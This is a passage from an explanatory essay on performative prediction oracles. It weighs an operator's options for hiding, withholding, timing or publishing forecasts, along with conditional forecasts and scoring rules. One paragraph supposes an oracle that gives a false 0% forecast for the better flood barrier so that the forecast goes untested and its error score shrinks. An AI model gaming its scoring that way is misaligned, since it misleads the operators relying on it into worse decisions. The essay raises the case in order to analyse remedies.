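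Under Heitzig's rule, the oracle reports a set of numbers. It starts with 40%, the founder's chance if it gives no answer. It then calculates that announcing 40% would lower her chance to 31%, and that announcing 31% would lower it to about 23%. Further steps lead to 10%, where the number stays. If the answer has to be an interval, the oracle reports 10% to 40%. The founder can adopt any part of that range as her own estimate, and her true chance will still be within the full range.

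The interval leaves out 80% and 90% because a founder who starts from 40% would never reach them. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every forecast that would come true. In this example, that version runs from 10% to 90%, which is more even-handed but gives the founder very little information.

The method depends on estimates of how people would react to answers the oracle never gives. Heitzig acknowledges that making these estimates is an open problem, because only the answer the oracle reports can be compared with an outcome.

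Heitzig's method allows for people reacting to "no answer", since that is one of the possible reports. But it treats the startup's chance of success after that report as fixed at 40%. Investors who know the rule, and who understand the startup as well as the oracle does, could work out that the hidden answer is the interval from 10% to 40% and respond to that. Their response would change the 40% chance, and the interval with it. A rule that leaves the oracle no discretion may therefore make its secret answers easier to guess.

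Oesterheld and colleagues' model has a similar gap because it assumes that the function f, which gives the outcome for each possible report, stays fixed. f averages over everything else, so it can include the behavior of people who never read the report. But if outsiders change their expectations as they learn the oracle's habits, f changes too, and a scoring rule designed for the old f may no longer keep forecasts close to the truth.

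### What an operator can do about it

No study in this literature compares the drawbacks of an oracle operator's options or examines how outsiders could verify them, so the table relies on inference from the models and cases covered so far.

| Option | What can still shape events | Main cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the oracle | The operator's actions, and any rumors | No outside scrutiny, and alarm if the secret gets out | Nothing, because a check would reveal the oracle |
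| Never act on its answers | The oracle's existence, and doubts about the promise | Almost all of the oracle's practical value | Sealed answers, opened after the outcome |
| Act by a rule fixed in advance | Actions that outsiders can decode | Poor decisions in situations the rule didn't foresee | The rule, compared with later records |
| Act late or in small steps | Faint clues that add up | Part of the benefit of knowing early | The timing and size of actions, but not the reasons |
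| Keep uniform silence | Known habits, guesses and the operator's actions | No warnings for the public | Every answer, released after a delay |
| Publish to all | Each answer as well as the oracle's habits | Forecasts that cause harm by coming true | The published answers, but not any others |

Besides being strategically useful, hiding the oracle's existence makes erasure work better. Outsiders who have never heard of the oracle can't learn its habits or notice when an answer is missing, so an erased answer predicts what would happen if the oracle told nobody anything. If the secret gets out, the oracle's forecasts may be wrong until it has learned from people who know about it, because it trained on the behavior of people who didn't.

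An operator that promises never to act on the oracle's answers could encrypt each one and divide the key among several outside bodies, which would open the answers once the outcomes were known. This would show what the oracle had answered, but it couldn't rule out that someone had kept a copy. People who doubted the promise would behave as if the operator were acting on the answers, and even perfect secrecy might not reassure people who feared the oracle itself.

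#### Acting by a rule

A fixed rule also lets the operator ask about the consequences of each action instead of asking what will happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many COVID-19 cases is above 50%. If an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, every such forecast is wrong. A forecast of 90% leads to distancing and few cases, while a forecast of 10% leads to an outbreak. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does.

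A forecast conditional on an action works if it affects the outcome only through that action. If an official leaks the forecast and people stay at home before the government decides, the conditional forecast can also fail. Outsiders who respond only to how the oracle usually behaves don't create this problem, because today's answer doesn't cause their response, but the forecast has to account for that response.

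Conditional forecasts create a new scoring problem, because the operator sees the result of only one action. Suppose a city has to build one of two flood barriers and chooses the one with the higher forecast chance of holding. One barrier actually has a 60% chance of holding and the other has a 5% chance. Honest forecasts lead the city to build the better barrier, and the oracle's average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If the oracle instead forecasts 0% for the better barrier and 5% for the worse one, the city builds the worse one. The false forecast is then never tested, and the oracle's average squared error is only 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05.

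One remedy is to make the decision at random now and then, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested, but a city might reasonably refuse to build a bad barrier for this purpose. Boeken and colleagues show that tying the oracle's score to how well the decision turns out for the operator also works, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

A published rule also makes visible actions easier to interpret. When outsiders in the grain market saw the operator buy, they raised their estimate of the chance of drought only to 66%, because the operator sometimes bought to restock. If it had published a rule of buying only when the infallible forecaster predicted drought, they would have raised their estimate to 100%. An operator can avoid this by giving auditors the rule in confidence and publishing it later, but then the public has to trust the auditors.

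#### Acting slowly

Acting in small steps makes each action less informative. Suppose the operator decides each week whether to buy a little grain, and buys with probability 55% if the forecast is drought and 45% if it isn't. One purchase raises outsiders' estimate of drought from 30% to only 34%. Six purchases in ten weeks, which is typical when the forecast is drought, would raise it to 39%. Ten purchases in ten weeks would raise it to 76%.

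The disguise is expensive because it lets the operator make little use of an infallible forecast. The operator buys in 55% of the weeks that precede a drought and 45% of other weeks. An operator that instead waits to buy until newspapers have reported the drought reveals nothing, but it also pays the higher price.

#### Silence and the problem of proof

If the operator keeps every answer secret, outsiders can't use published answers to learn how the oracle tends to answer. Secrecy therefore prevents the process that raised the company forecast from 6 to 10.5, unless outsiders learn those tendencies from the operator's actions or guess them from a similar model.

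If an operator proves that it withholds every answer, regardless of content, the answers may start to shape events again. Each time the oracle gives an answer, the operator could publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the answer. It could then release the answers a few years later, as the Federal Reserve does with its forecasts. But outsiders could use this complete record of past answers to predict the ones that are still secret.

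The operator could reduce this risk by releasing old answers only after it replaced the oracle with a substantially different one. It could also let a few inspectors read the archive on the public's behalf. Either option gives outsiders weaker proof than immediate access to the full archive would.

#### Publishing everything

Publishing an oracle's answers ends the guessing about them and gives everyone the warning at the same time, but it also lets each answer fully influence events. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* points out that accurate predictions of social events are often undesirable. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run and forecasting a 10% chance are both perfectly accurate.

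The practical influence of published forecasts is uncertain. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines whether prices on election prediction markets become self-fulfilling by attracting donors and press coverage to the favorite. It also describes how the prices could be self-defeating if supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home. Donors and journalists see polls and debates at the same time as market prices, so nobody has yet isolated the prices' effect.

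An operator that publishes its oracle's answers can limit the damage by asking questions whose best answer stays the same after people have heard it, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend. "Which of these companies will have the largest profit?" may qualify if one company is far ahead, but "Will this bank suffer a run?" does not.

An operator that publishes the oracle's answers could still withhold some of them, or keep a second set of questions for its own use. To rule this out, outsiders would need to inspect a complete log of the oracle's questions and answers, and to know that no other copy was running elsewhere.
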